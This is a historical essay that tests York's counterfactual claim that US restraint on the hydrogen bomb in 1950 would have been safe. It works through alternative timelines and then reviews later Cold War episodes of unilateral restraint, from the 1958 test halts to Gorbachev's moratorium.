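Writers can easily shape an account of what might have been to suit their politics. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses six criteria that Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed in 1996 to make this harder. Under these criteria, the writer should say exactly what changes and what follows from it, and should change as few known facts as possible. The principles that connect the change to its result must be consistent with each other and with the change. They should also agree with established theory and statistics, and have consequences that can be checked in the real world.

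Consistency is the easiest of these to get wrong. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the American economy would have grown without railways, and assumed that people would have developed cars instead. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, repeats the objection that the technology behind the car would also have made railways possible. It would be a similar mistake to assume that having no American test to learn from would have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb designers, but that they would have learned nothing from a later American test in 1955.

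Levy also recommends short chains of events, because small doubts accumulate. Five steps that are each 80 per cent likely have only about one chance in three of all happening. He warns that later events may return history to its original course. He cites McGeorge Bundy's remark about the 1965 attack on an American base at Pleiku, often called a cause of the escalation in Vietnam. "Pleikus are like streetcars," Bundy said, meaning that another would soon have come along.

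In York's alternative histories, Truman makes one different decision. He declines to start a programme for the Super in early 1950 but follows the rest of the General Advisory Committee's advice, so work on fission bombs and boosters speeds up. The change is clear but bigger than it looks, because by Levy's standard a change is not small if leaders rejected the option for fear of the reaction at home, and Truman was worried about Congress and the public. Virmajoki argues that a far-fetched counterfactual can still explain something. In his example, a car hits a wall at 100 kilometres an hour, and it is useful to know that nobody would have been hurt at 40, even if the driver was unlikely to slow down. York's exercise can likewise show what restraint would have done, even if Truman was unlikely to choose it.

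### York's two alternative worlds

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York first considered the best possible outcome, in which very large, cheap bombs were invented late enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to deal with them. He thought both men were more seriously interested in arms limitation than Truman and Stalin. He put the chance of this outcome at much less than even, but thought the benefit would be so great that it justified at least a small risk. He then tried to estimate that risk.

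He described two less happy outcomes, the "most probable alternative world" and the "worst plausible alternative world". In both, the Soviet government ignores American restraint and tests the Layer Cake on schedule in August 1953. By then the United States has already tested King, its 500-kiloton fission bomb. (Bethe had proposed King as a substitute for the Super. It could have been tested before November 1952, but the test series had to wait for the much more complicated Mike device.) The Layer Cake therefore lets the Soviet Union match, but not exceed, the damage the United States can do with one bomb.

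York assumed that the Soviet Layer Cake test of August 1953 would have shocked Washington into a crash programme. The Americans actually tested Mike about 32 months after Truman's all-out order of March 1950, and 32 months from August 1953 is April 1956. York thought they would probably have been faster if they had started in 1953. The Soviet test would have won the programme more support than it had in 1950, and the Americans would have had three more years of theory, some results from booster tests and better computers. The fast machines of the early 1950s were only just coming into use when Mike's designers needed them. York put the first American two-stage test between September 1955 and April 1956.

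In the worst plausible world, the Soviet two-stage test still takes place in November 1955, and the United States is anywhere from about two months ahead to about five months behind. In the most probable world, the Soviet test slips to 1957 or 1958, because Soviet designers have neither the stimulus of the Mike test nor its fallout to study. The United States then leads by between nine months and a little over three years. York called the common belief that restraint would have led to some sort of disaster "almost surely wrong".

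York was not a neutral judge. Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors* (2011), a blog post about his book of the same name, quotes the book's preface, in which he says that American policies made the arms race advance "at a substantially faster pace than was really necessary" for American security. But he gave his dates and his reasons for them, so we can change one assumption at a time and see how the result changes.

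### What the Soviet documents change

In York's story the explosion of the Layer Cake restarts the American programme, so the result depends on intervals more than on calendar dates. In months:

Soviet lead = time Washington takes to decide + American time from decision to test − Soviet time from the Layer Cake to the two-stage test

In the worst plausible case, Washington decides at once, the Americans need 25 to 32 months, and the Soviets need 27. The Soviets therefore finish somewhere between two months after the Americans and five months before them.

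York overestimated how much Soviet designers learned from Mike's fallout, which weakens his case for a long Soviet delay. But without American tests, the designers would still have lacked proof that a two-stage bomb was possible. If that had delayed them by a year, their two-stage test would have come in November 1956, and the United States would have led by seven to fourteen months.

The delay also has a rough upper limit, because an American test in York's alternative world would have given Soviet designers the same proof later. After the test of March 1954, they found the two-stage idea within a few months at most, and they tested a bomb about twenty months after Goncharov's date for the discovery. If they had taken as long after an American test between September 1955 and April 1956, they would have tested between the middle of 1957 and early 1958. These dates almost exactly match York's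 for his most probable world, and this estimate does not depend on fallout. But they now look like the latest likely dates, since the designers had already written down most of the concept in January 1954 and might have found the rest by themselves.

Truman's announcement very probably prompted the Soviet decree of February 1950, and without the announcement Beria might have waited a year or longer. But York also assumed that the two programmes had started independently, and wrote that both countries began high-priority work at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950.

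If this had moved every Soviet date back by a year, the Layer Cake would have come in August 1954 and the Americans would have restarted a year later than in York's account. The lead would have been the same, but both countries would have had the two-stage bomb a year later. York missed this gain from restraint because he held the Soviet schedule fixed until August 1953.

The delay could also have hurt the United States if it had affected the Layer Cake but not the two-stage bomb. The United States would then have been alarmed a year late, while the Soviet two-stage bomb would have come on time, giving the Soviet Union a lead of 10 to 17 months. The full version of this is hard to believe, because the two-stage bomb depended on the work done for the Layer Cake, but a milder version is quite possible. Soviet plants were producing lithium-6 by January 1953, more than a year before the designers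 found the two-stage idea, so a delay of several months in the factories could have held up the Layer Cake but not the later bomb.

York's calculation seems most optimistic in allowing Washington no time to decide. Truman took five months after the first Soviet fission test to choose the hydrogen bomb. Another five-month delay in 1953 would have put the American test between February and September 1956, and in the worst plausible world the Soviet Union would have led by three to ten months. Eisenhower's officials might have argued for longer, because the Layer Cake was no more powerful than a bomb the United States already had.

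### Whether the Americans would have found the design

A restart would have produced a two-stage bomb only if somebody had thought of one. Bethe wrote *Observations on the Development of the H-Bomb* (Bethe, 1989) in 1954, while its contents were still secret. In it he gives some reasons to agree with York and one strong reason to doubt him.

Bethe thought a hydrogen bomb required a good idea, a capable team, highly developed fission bombs and fast computers. Los Alamos only began to have good enough fission bombs in 1950 or 1951. The computers of 1952 could do in days what would have taken the laboratory months in 1947. A programme that began in 1953 would have had good enough fission bombs and fast computers from the start.

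By holding back, the United States would probably also have avoided the mistakes of 1950. Los Alamos spent much of that year preparing a test connected with the original Super, while Stanislaw Ulam was finding that another part of the design had serious problems. Ulam began those calculations on his own initiative, and the laboratory had been planning to check the design by computer since 1948. Unless restraint had stopped this theoretical work, the Americans would very likely have known by 1953 that the original Super would not work.

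But knowing that one design fails does not show how to make one that works. Bethe compared the two-stage idea with the discovery of fission, which nobody had found by looking for a way to release nuclear energy. He believed that concentrated work on the original Super would never have led to the two-stage idea, and that it would be "folly to count on" such miracles. York assumed one in arriving at his date of April 1956. He allowed the Americans about a year to find the idea and twenty months to build the device, as long as these steps actually took.

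Bethe's account of the discovery makes that assumption more reasonable than his comparison suggests. Ulam made his part of the discovery while studying fission weapons, and the General Advisory Committee wanted more work on those. Teller added his part within a month, probably helped by work on the George device, which Los Alamos planned only after Truman's decision. If the United States had held back, Ulam might have had his idea anyway, but Teller would have been less prepared to improve it.

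The Americans might have worked out the whole idea of a two-stage bomb by August 1953. After twenty months of work, they would have tested one in April 1955, seven months before the Soviet test, even if the Soviet programme had not been delayed. Or they might have missed the idea until the Soviet Union exploded its own two-stage bomb in November 1955. That explosion would have shown them that such a bomb could work, and they were good at analysing debris. If they had needed a few months to see the idea and twenty more to build a device, they would have tested it around the autumn of 1957, two years after the Soviet Union.

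The first three rows of the table show the actual history and York's two worlds, and the other rows apply his intervals to different assumptions.

| Case | Layer Cake | Soviet two-stage test | American two-stage test | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual history | August 1953 | November 1955 | November 1952 | United States by 3 years |
| York's worst plausible world | August 1953 | November 1955 | September 1955 to April 1956 | Between United States by 2 months and Soviet Union by 5 |
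| York's most probable world | August 1953 | 1957 or 1958 | September 1955 to April 1956 | United States by 9 months to 3 years |
| Soviets lose a year without American tests | August 1953 | November 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 | United States by 7 to 14 months |
| Soviets lose that year and also start a year later | August 1954 | November 1957 | September 1956 to April 1957 | United States by 7 to 14 months |
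| Only the Layer Cake is a year late | August 1954 | November 1955 | September 1956 to April 1957 | Soviet Union by 10 to 17 months |
| Worst plausible world, but Washington takes five months to decide | August 1953 | November 1955 | February to September 1956 | Soviet Union by 3 to 10 months |
| Americans miss the idea until the Soviet test | August 1953 | November 1955 | About autumn 1957 | Soviet Union by about 2 years |

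The most likely outcome seems to be that the Soviet Union would have been delayed by one or two years and the United States would have kept a small lead. The Soviet Union would probably have lost some time because its order would have come later and there would have been no American tests, while the Americans would probably have lost a few months to argument. This is less favorable to the United States than the outcome York thought most probable. There was perhaps a one in three chance that the Soviet Union would have tested first, though nobody can calculate this properly. In nearly every version, the United States would have given up most of its actual three-year lead.

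### Whether the restraint would have lasted

These calculations all assume that the United States would have held back for more than three and a half years, until the Layer Cake exploded. Levy's warning about events that push history back onto its course applies here. If Truman had rejected the Super on 31 January 1950, he would have learned within days that Klaus Fuchs had confessed to spying. Bundy wrote in The New York Review of Books that the confession came too late to influence Truman but would have mattered much more had he been leaning against the bomb. The Korean War began in June. Senator McMahon had already hinted to the White House that Congress might react badly without a crash programme, and by the summer he would have had a much stronger case for one.

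If Truman had given in that July, the Americans might have tested by the spring of 1953 and still led by about two and a half years. The Soviet government might have waited for the later American announcement before ordering its own bomb, which would have delayed it by about five months. Holding back so briefly would have been fairly safe for the United States but would hardly have slowed the Soviet Union.

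The domestic pressure also makes it less plausible that any president could have kept up York's longer restraint, and more plausible that the programme would have restarted promptly after August 1953. York was probably right that a programme provoked by a Soviet test would have had broader support than Truman's did in 1950.

### Whether second place would have mattered

York thought that a difference of a few months in the first tests would not have mattered much, because building a stockpile takes years. Production would have mattered more, and the United States was far ahead in it. The estimates below come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table published by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition.

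| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | American warheads for each Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 74 |
| 1951 | 640 | 25 | 26 |
| 1952 | 1,005 | 50 | 20 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 12 |
| 1954 | 2,063 | 150 | 14 |
| 1955 | 3,057 | 200 | 15 |
| 1956 | 4,618 | 426 | 11 |

These are older estimates. The official American totals in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) are somewhat lower, and the Soviet numbers are uncertain. The American totals for later years also include some hydrogen bombs. The United States would not have had these if it had held back, but it could have used the same material to make more fission bombs. None of this changes the general picture. According to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), the United States led the Soviet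 Union in numbers by six to ten years during the buildup.

If the Soviet Union had built the first two-stage bomb, it would still have needed a long time to overcome this. In 1949 Lee DuBridge estimated that the 100 or so deliverable hydrogen bombs the Defense Department feared would need as much fissile material as 400 fission bombs. That was twice the estimated Soviet stockpile of 1955. His figure is very rough because he was thinking of the original Super design, but the Soviet Union clearly could not have built such a force in five months.

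The United States would also have had King, a large fission bomb. York estimated that the Soviet bomb of November 1955 yielded about three megatons, a fifth as much as Bravo. At that yield, it would have damaged a little over three times as much ground as King. Goncharov adds that its designers had halved the yield to protect people living near the test site, so the full version might have damaged about five times as much ground as King. That would have been a real advantage, but the United States could have made up for it with several large fission bombs.

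Goncharov also gives a reason to think that York's estimate of five months was too short. The Soviet two-stage bomb of 1955 was a weapon dropped from an aircraft, whereas Mike was an experimental device, and the Americans did not test a design readily adaptable to aircraft until sixteen months after it. If they had started late and followed the same path, they would have tested a device like Mike in April 1956 and a usable design in August 1957, 21 months after the Soviet Union had a deliverable bomb. They might have skipped the experimental stage, because they already knew about the more practical fuel that the Soviet bomb used. But without a hydrogen bomb programme, they might not have built the plant that enriched lithium for that fuel.

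The Soviet Union might not have profited even from a 21-month monopoly. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts 2,200 American strategic warheads that bombers could deliver in 1955. If a surprise attack had destroyed nine in ten of them, the remaining 220 would have roughly equalled the entire Soviet stockpile. But those warheads would have needed aircraft and bases, and McMahon had worried that a Soviet attack would destroy those too. The comparison still makes a Soviet victory look very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out terrible damage to the United States, which Soviet fission bombs could also have caused.

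Lewis Strauss feared that the Soviet Union would not give the Americans time to catch up. He had Stalin in mind, but Stalin died in March 1953. In York's worst plausible world, the Soviet Union gets its monopoly nearly three years after his death. His successors would have had to risk war against a much larger American stockpile for an advantage that was about to disappear. Threats are easier to imagine than an attack. A Soviet leader might have tried to frighten America's allies, as Gordon Dean had feared, and the larger American stockpile might not have reassured them.

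Bethe, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, then helped to build it, and wished that nobody had, wrote in 1954 that the American position would not have been "untenable" even if only the Russians had developed it. But he also thought the actual balance of power was much more favourable to the United States than it would have been in that case, and he was glad of that.

Bundy predicted political damage for a president who renounced the bomb, and that damage would have come sooner than any military harm. The Soviet government announced a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, and few voters would have cared that it was only a single-stage design. Much of the blame would have fallen on Truman, who had left office by then, and on his party. Eisenhower would have had strong reasons to restart the programme.

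### What York's argument depends on

York could treat who tested first as a minor matter because the United States had a large reserve of other weapons. In 1950 it had perhaps 70 warheads for each Soviet one, and it kept a large advantage through the years when it might have fallen behind on the hydrogen bomb. If the two stockpiles had been roughly equal, a two-year Soviet lead in multi-megaton bombs would have been far more dangerous. The General Advisory Committee's request for more fission bombs was therefore an essential part of its advice.

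The argument also requires a rival whose progress is visible. The Americans could not have restarted their programme in response to the Layer Cake test if they had not detected it. Holloway pointed out in Physics Today that the first Soviet fission test might have stayed secret if the Americans had not set up their long-range detection system in time. By 1953 they could detect a Soviet test and learn a good deal from the debris, but they had little idea what Soviet designers were working on between tests, so they would have learned of a two-stage bomb only when it exploded. York's worst plausible world is tolerable largely because the Soviets tested the Layer Cake 27 months before their two-stage bomb. If they had gone straight to a two-stage bomb, the Americans would have had no such warning and might have been about two years behind.

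Finally, the United States had to keep enough research going to restart quickly. In his essay, Bethe described a middle course that would have done this. Los Alamos could have stepped up its theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb without building any major hardware, so that the government could consider the decision carefully without losing technical time. York assumed somewhat less research, with theoretical work continuing as it had before Truman's decision and booster tests going ahead.

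Los Alamos might have found it harder to keep its scientists than its calculations. Its theoretical division grew from 22 scientists to 35 during 1950, while the hydrogen bomb programme was under way. When Bethe visited that April and defended the General Advisory Committee's position, he met "almost universal hostility" from a laboratory enthusiastic about the bomb. Some of those scientists might not have stayed to study a weapon that their government had promised never to build. If the programme had later restarted, each month spent replacing them would have lengthened a Soviet lead or shortened an American one by a month.

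## How Soviet leaders read later acts of restraint

Stalin would very probably have refused to match an American renunciation of the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov thought Stalin would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Stalin was unusually suspicious. Between 1958 and 1991, his successors saw the United States hold back several times and tried restraint themselves. In a few of these cases, someone present recorded what the Soviet leader said.

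### When a concession calms a rival and when it emboldens one

Two states that mainly fear each other may each arm in self-defence, and so give the other a reason to arm. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Restraint can ease it, because a state that feels safer needs fewer weapons. But if the rival wants to expand, restraint gives it a chance to do so. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Robert Jervis (2001) used Soviet documents to ask which of these situations fitted the Cold War.

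A teaching memo on Jervis's earlier work, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, explains which states are likely to mistake a concession for weakness. The most dangerous is a state that knows its aims are larger than it admits. It assumes that others have guessed those aims, so it concludes that anyone who still makes concessions must be afraid. Strong states are also more likely to think their threats have worked. The consequences of being wrong matter too. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argued that states cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm.

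By these standards Soviet leaders look like poor candidates for reassurance. In 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a former foreign minister, privately told an American reporter that Moscow would answer Western concessions with more demands. Jervis thinks Stalin needed foreign enemies to justify his rule, and finds it hard to imagine what would have made him feel secure. Stalin's successors expected peace to last, but they also expected communism to spread and thought it their duty to help. In January 1967 the Politburo adopted a memorandum by the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, which described American policy as an attempt to preserve the status quo. These leaders objected to the status quo itself, and they did not need a gesture from Washington to show them that the Americans were not planning conquest.

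The psychologist Charles Osgood thought restraint could still work if a government took small steps, none large enough to endanger the country. In a 1962 book, he proposed that one side announce a limited concession in advance, invite the other to respond in some way, and keep making such moves for a considerable time even if no response came. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, in *Unilateral Initiatives*, admired the idea but doubted that it was politically feasible. He thought its supporters overestimated how alike the two societies were becoming and underestimated how much officials, voters and arms workers had invested in the conflict.

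A rival also has to believe what it is told. A government that intends to cheat can make a promise as easily as an honest one, so a rival learns more from an act that outsiders can see and that a cheat would be reluctant to take, such as scrapping weapons it wants. But statements can also be informative. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crisis bargaining in which a threatened state can arm, look for allies or strike first, and in that model even statements that carry no direct penalty can change the threatened state's view of an adversary's intentions.

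### The test halts of 1958

Khrushchev moved first, announcing a cut in Soviet troops in January 1958 and inviting Western governments to copy it. American diplomats, in a report published by the U.S. Department of State, guessed that he was trying to encourage the Western public to favour relaxing defence efforts. On 31 March the Soviet government announced that it was stopping all nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to do the same.

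The Soviet Union had just finished an intense series of tests when it announced its halt, and the Americans were about to start one. Eisenhower wrote back that the timing seemed "peculiar". *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA based on American documents, finds that the announcement still affected American policy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Eisenhower that insisting on the right to test was shielding the Soviet Union from pressure to accept American proposals. The halt thus worked by embarrassing the United States in front of other countries, without persuading anyone in Washington that Khrushchev was sincere.

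Eisenhower went ahead with his tests and added some in case he decided to stop afterwards. In August he announced a halt that would begin on 31 October. Khrushchev had already lost patience and ordered his scientists to prepare to resume testing.

Sakharov objected because he thought such a quick reversal would destroy trust in the Soviet Union. That year he had calculated that radiation from each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually kill up to 10,000 people, and Khrushchev had approved his article on the subject for publication abroad, where it made the Americans look bad. Sakharov persuaded Kurchatov to tell Khrushchev that computers and limited experiments could replace many tests. Khrushchev disagreed, and Soviet testing resumed on 30 September.

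CNA counts 17 Soviet tests by the end of October and two more on 1 and 3 November, after the American halt had begun. Eisenhower kept the halt in place despite those two tests. Neither country then tested openly for almost three years, though Eisenhower approved, without telling the public, some experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.

This was real reciprocity, since both sides gave something up. American officials disagreed about which side lost more. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, expected the halt to preserve the American lead, while the Defense Department thought it would put the United States at a military disadvantage. It is unclear why Khrushchev proposed a halt that might have kept the Soviet Union behind. He may have thought that the propaganda value justified the risk, or that he could always resume testing, as he did after six months.

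Each side could easily detect the other's tests in the atmosphere, but underground tests were harder to detect. In January 1959 Killian reported that seismographs could reliably detect underground explosions only above about 20 kilotons, rather than above 5, as scientists had believed. Washington therefore wanted many more inspections, but Moscow regarded inspectors as spies. American intelligence concluded in April 1961 that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because exposure would have done them too much harm. But the possibility of secret tests gave Washington opponents of the testing halt a strong argument.

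The commitments had also become looser. In August 1959 the Soviet government made its restraint conditional, promising not to test as long as the Western powers did not. When the American commitment expired at the end of that year, Eisenhower said the United States was free to test, but it continued to abstain. France had promised nothing and began testing in 1960.

### Khrushchev's decision to resume

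On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev called the leading weapons scientists to the Kremlin and told them that tests would resume that autumn. The announcement surprised them, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Big Ivan, The Tsar Bomba (“King of Bombs”)*, which draws on the designers' own accounts. He gave a political reason, the worsening international situation, and did not ask whether the scientists needed the tests.

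Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note during the meeting. He wrote that resuming tests would help the Americans by letting them improve their own weapons, and would do irreparable harm to the test ban talks and to disarmament, according to *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb. Against Nuclear Testing*, a chapter of the biography on sakharov.space. At dinner Khrushchev lectured him for half an hour. He said the Soviet Union must not carry out fewer tests than the United States. It had to conduct its policy from a position of strength, and its opponents understood no other language. He told Sakharov to make bombs and leave politics to the specialists.

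In his *Memoirs*, Sakharov adds that Khrushchev complained about Kennedy, whom he had met in Vienna in June. Kennedy had asked him not to demand too much, and Khrushchev wondered what use such a president was. By this account, Khrushchev thought less of Kennedy for his caution. Jervis writes that Khrushchev pressed Kennedy hard when he thought him inexperienced and weak. But the two had argued mainly about Berlin at Vienna, so the complaint is poor evidence that Khrushchev despised the Americans for not testing. Sakharov's account may also be unreliable, since he wrote it some twenty years later and remembered the dinner as a humiliation.

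American intelligence had to guess why Khrushchev resumed testing. Its estimate of 7 September, printed as the U.S. Department of State's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), supposed that he decided in late July, because an air show, a suspension of troop cuts and a bigger defence budget had failed to soften the West over Berlin and he needed something more forceful. But he spoke to the scientists on 10 July, two days after announcing the troop and budget measures and one day after the air show, which was too soon for him to be reacting to their failure.

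The estimate may have been right on other points. It thought that the Soviet military wanted the tests, and that Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. They had some reason to expect this. Two days after Kennedy's election, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission had called publicly for early underground tests. Kennedy himself came back from Vienna asking how to end the talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, conclude that pressure on both sides ended the moratorium. (Britain was an exception. Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance to resume and no strong lobbying from British soldiers or weapons scientists.)

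The Soviet government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing, and did so on 1 September. The United States followed on 15 September with hurried underground tests that taught it little, and did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. By then, American scientists had studied the Soviet tests and concluded, according to Time's *The Grimmest Meeting*, that Soviet designers were getting far more energy from each pound of bomb and could build almost any warhead the Americans had. The halt therefore set the United States back somewhat, largely because the Soviet Union had prepared to end it and the United States had not. In response, according to Time's *Decision to Test*, Kennedy by early 1962 wanted any test ban to include inspection for signs that the Soviets were preparing to test.

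On 30 October, sixteen weeks after the Kremlin meeting, the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever tested. It was too heavy for any Soviet bomber to carry as far as the United States and had almost no military use. Khrushchev had announced the test in advance and timed it for the closing days of a party congress. The Atlantic Council's *Berlin 1961* portrays that congress as his celebration of Kennedy's acquiescence in the Berlin Wall.

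The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* reports that Sakharov led the work on the bomb he had not wanted to test, and halved its power to limit the fallout. He still believed in deterrence, and afterwards he worried that no aircraft could deliver such a weapon. He imagined a giant torpedo that would carry it into enemy ports, until an admiral told him that the idea was repugnant. According to the same account, Khrushchev called him "a moral crystal among scientists", but he did not take Sakharov's advice.

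The resumption hurt the Soviet Union politically. Time reported protests by Danish workers, Japanese peace campaigners and a Nigerian trade union leader who had thought the Soviet Union was on his side against French tests in the Sahara. American intelligence suspected that Khrushchev had expected this and was counting on fear of war to make neutral countries press Washington for concessions.

### Kennedy's halt and the treaty of 1963

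In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. He also announced that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators agreed on a treaty in less than two weeks, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it on 5 August.

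Khrushchev had rejected almost the same idea in April 1959, when Eisenhower offered to ban only atmospheric tests, and had called it "deceptive to the world". The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later treated Kennedy's initiatives as a real-life experiment in Osgood's method, and the speech did follow much of that method. Kennedy announced a limited step and left room for a response. He risked very little, because the United States had finished its latest atmospheric series the previous November, underground tests could continue, and everyone would know if the Soviet Union broke the halt.

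Khrushchev told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that Kennedy's speech was the best by any American president since Roosevelt, and Soviet newspapers printed it in full. He had diplomatic reasons to flatter Harriman, but the printing is some evidence that he thought the speech was sincere, since leaders do not usually let their own public read a speech they think is a trick. Much of it was about Soviet suffering in the war and the two countries' common interest in avoiding another. Khrushchev may have cared about those words as much as about the halt, which would fit Trager's point about statements that a leader can make without giving anything up.

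But Soviet scientists had begun pressing for the same agreement before Kennedy spoke. In September 1962 two Soviet laboratories had produced bombs of almost identical power. Sakharov tried to stop one of the tests, and offered to withdraw his own laboratory's bomb and let the rival laboratory win. Both tests went ahead, two days apart. The minister in charge moved the second one several hours earlier so that Sakharov could not interfere, and Sakharov put his head down on his desk and wept.

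The following spring, according to sakharov.space, Sakharov's colleague Viktor Adamsky drafted a memorandum to Khrushchev that proposed banning tests in the three environments where outsiders could detect them. Sakharov used his connections to get the idea to the leadership quickly, and this argument, unlike his earlier ones, suited Khrushchev. Sakharov may have played an important part in the test ban treaty, and he was proud of it.

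Khrushchev had other reasons to agree. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. American intelligence believed that China had been pressing him not to sign a test ban, but by 1963 his quarrel with China was so bad that he had little to lose there by signing. Both countries had also just finished large series of tests. It seems most likely that he was already close to accepting a limited ban and that Kennedy made it easier for him to say so.

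Horowitz counted the treaty as a success for unilateral initiatives because Moscow had urged it first. That judgment is too generous, since proposing an agreement is not the same as holding back. The treaty also let both countries keep developing new weapons through underground tests, which they did for almost three decades. It greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

### Sakharov's letter on missile defence

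By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow to shoot down incoming missiles. In January President Lyndon Johnson said he would hold off deploying an American system while he tried to arrange talks on limiting both. In June he raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Kosygin could not see why anyone would want to limit weapons that protected people.

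In July Sakharov sent the leadership a nine-page secret letter with two technical appendices. He argued that the moratorium on missile defences the Americans were proposing would benefit the Soviet Union, and that a race to build such defences would make nuclear war much more likely. He also asked permission to publish an article in a Soviet newspaper, which he thought would help American scientists restrain their own hawks. The authorities refused. Historians can now read the letter in the Sakharov Archives in Moscow.

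Johnson's restraint did not last. In September 1967 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced a limited missile defence system, and in June 1968 the Senate voted to keep funding it. Within days Gromyko said the Soviet Union was ready to talk. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks for more than a year. In May 1972 Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each.

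These dates support the view that Moscow bargained only when the Americans had something to trade, but they do not prove it. Soviet engineers were having trouble with the Moscow system, and the leadership may have come to doubt that missile defence was worth the money. The government took five years to accept roughly what Sakharov had recommended, and its refusal to let him publish suggests that his letter had persuaded nobody with the power to decide.

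Sakharov later gave more weight to bargaining strength. In *A Discussion about Arms Control with Andrei D. Sakharov* (2000), the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel recalls two messages that Sakharov sent from internal exile in 1983. He told American supporters of arms control that Moscow would never give up its giant land-based missiles, or the missiles it aimed at Western Europe, unless the United States deployed comparable ones. The Reagan administration liked this advice more than the arms control supporters did. Sakharov had wanted his own government to accept an American offer of restraint in 1967, but by 1983 he was warning the Americans not to expect much from restraint alone. His later view may owe something to bitterness, since he had been out of favour with Soviet leaders for fifteen of the years between, but he had also observed them closely for two decades.

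### The renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that, whatever other countries did, the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. This is the closest later parallel to what the General Advisory Committee's majority wanted in 1949, but it is not exact, because the United States already had these weapons and Nixon's advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal.

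In 1972 Moscow appeared to respond well by signing a treaty that banned biological weapons but had no provision for inspections. It then secretly enlarged its own programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas trace the expansion to the early 1970s in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history that relies heavily on interviews with people who had worked in the programme. The government set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and the whole effort eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

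One explanation is that Soviet officials did not believe Nixon. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had merely hidden their programme better. But Alibek joined after the important decisions, and people who break a treaty have a motive to say that the other side was breaking it too. Pressure also came from inside the country. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov told the leadership that the Soviet Union was falling behind in genetics, and military money was a good way to catch up. The military archives are still largely closed, so nobody outside can say how the leaders weighed these reasons.

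American intelligence may have made the disbelief worse. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in 2000 that American counter-intelligence had used double agents to convince Moscow that the United States had a secret biological weapons programme. The purpose was apparently to make the Soviets waste money. If Soviet leaders received these reports and believed them, Nixon's announcement would have looked like a lie. Garthoff could not show that this happened.

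Even without the deception, Moscow would have found the renunciation hard to check, because a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. Fermi and Rabi had relied on test explosions to reveal a breach of their pledge, but biological weapons gave no such signal. Soviet leaders could therefore doubt the Americans indefinitely and cheat with little fear of discovery.

Unilateral restraint failed about as badly as it could here, since the Soviet Union accepted the agreement and then sped up its program. This failure did little visible harm to American security because the United States could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Conant had made roughly the same argument for relying on fission bombs instead of building the Super.

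### Gorbachev's halt and the withdrawals of 1991

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the halt several times, and in 1986 he let American scientists install seismographs near the main Soviet test site. The Reagan administration continued testing, saying that it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of its own, and that nobody could properly verify a ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

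American officials were about as suspicious of Gorbachev as Eisenhower had been of Khrushchev, but this time the suspicion was probably mistaken. A government can dismiss a rival's restraint as propaganda even without a leader like Stalin.

In February 1987 Sakharov, newly released from exile, discussed arms control in his Moscow flat with von Hippel and Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists. Sakharov and Stone agreed that the Soviet government should stop making missile cuts depend on limits to Reagan's planned missile defence. The KGB recorded the conversation and sent Gorbachev a partial transcript. He underlined comparisons of the two arsenals and a remark that the United States had begun to deploy its new MX missile. Von Hippel thinks Gorbachev was glad to get information that had not come through his own bureaucracy. About two weeks later Gorbachev agreed to negotiate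 separately on medium-range missiles, though there is no evidence that the transcript influenced him.

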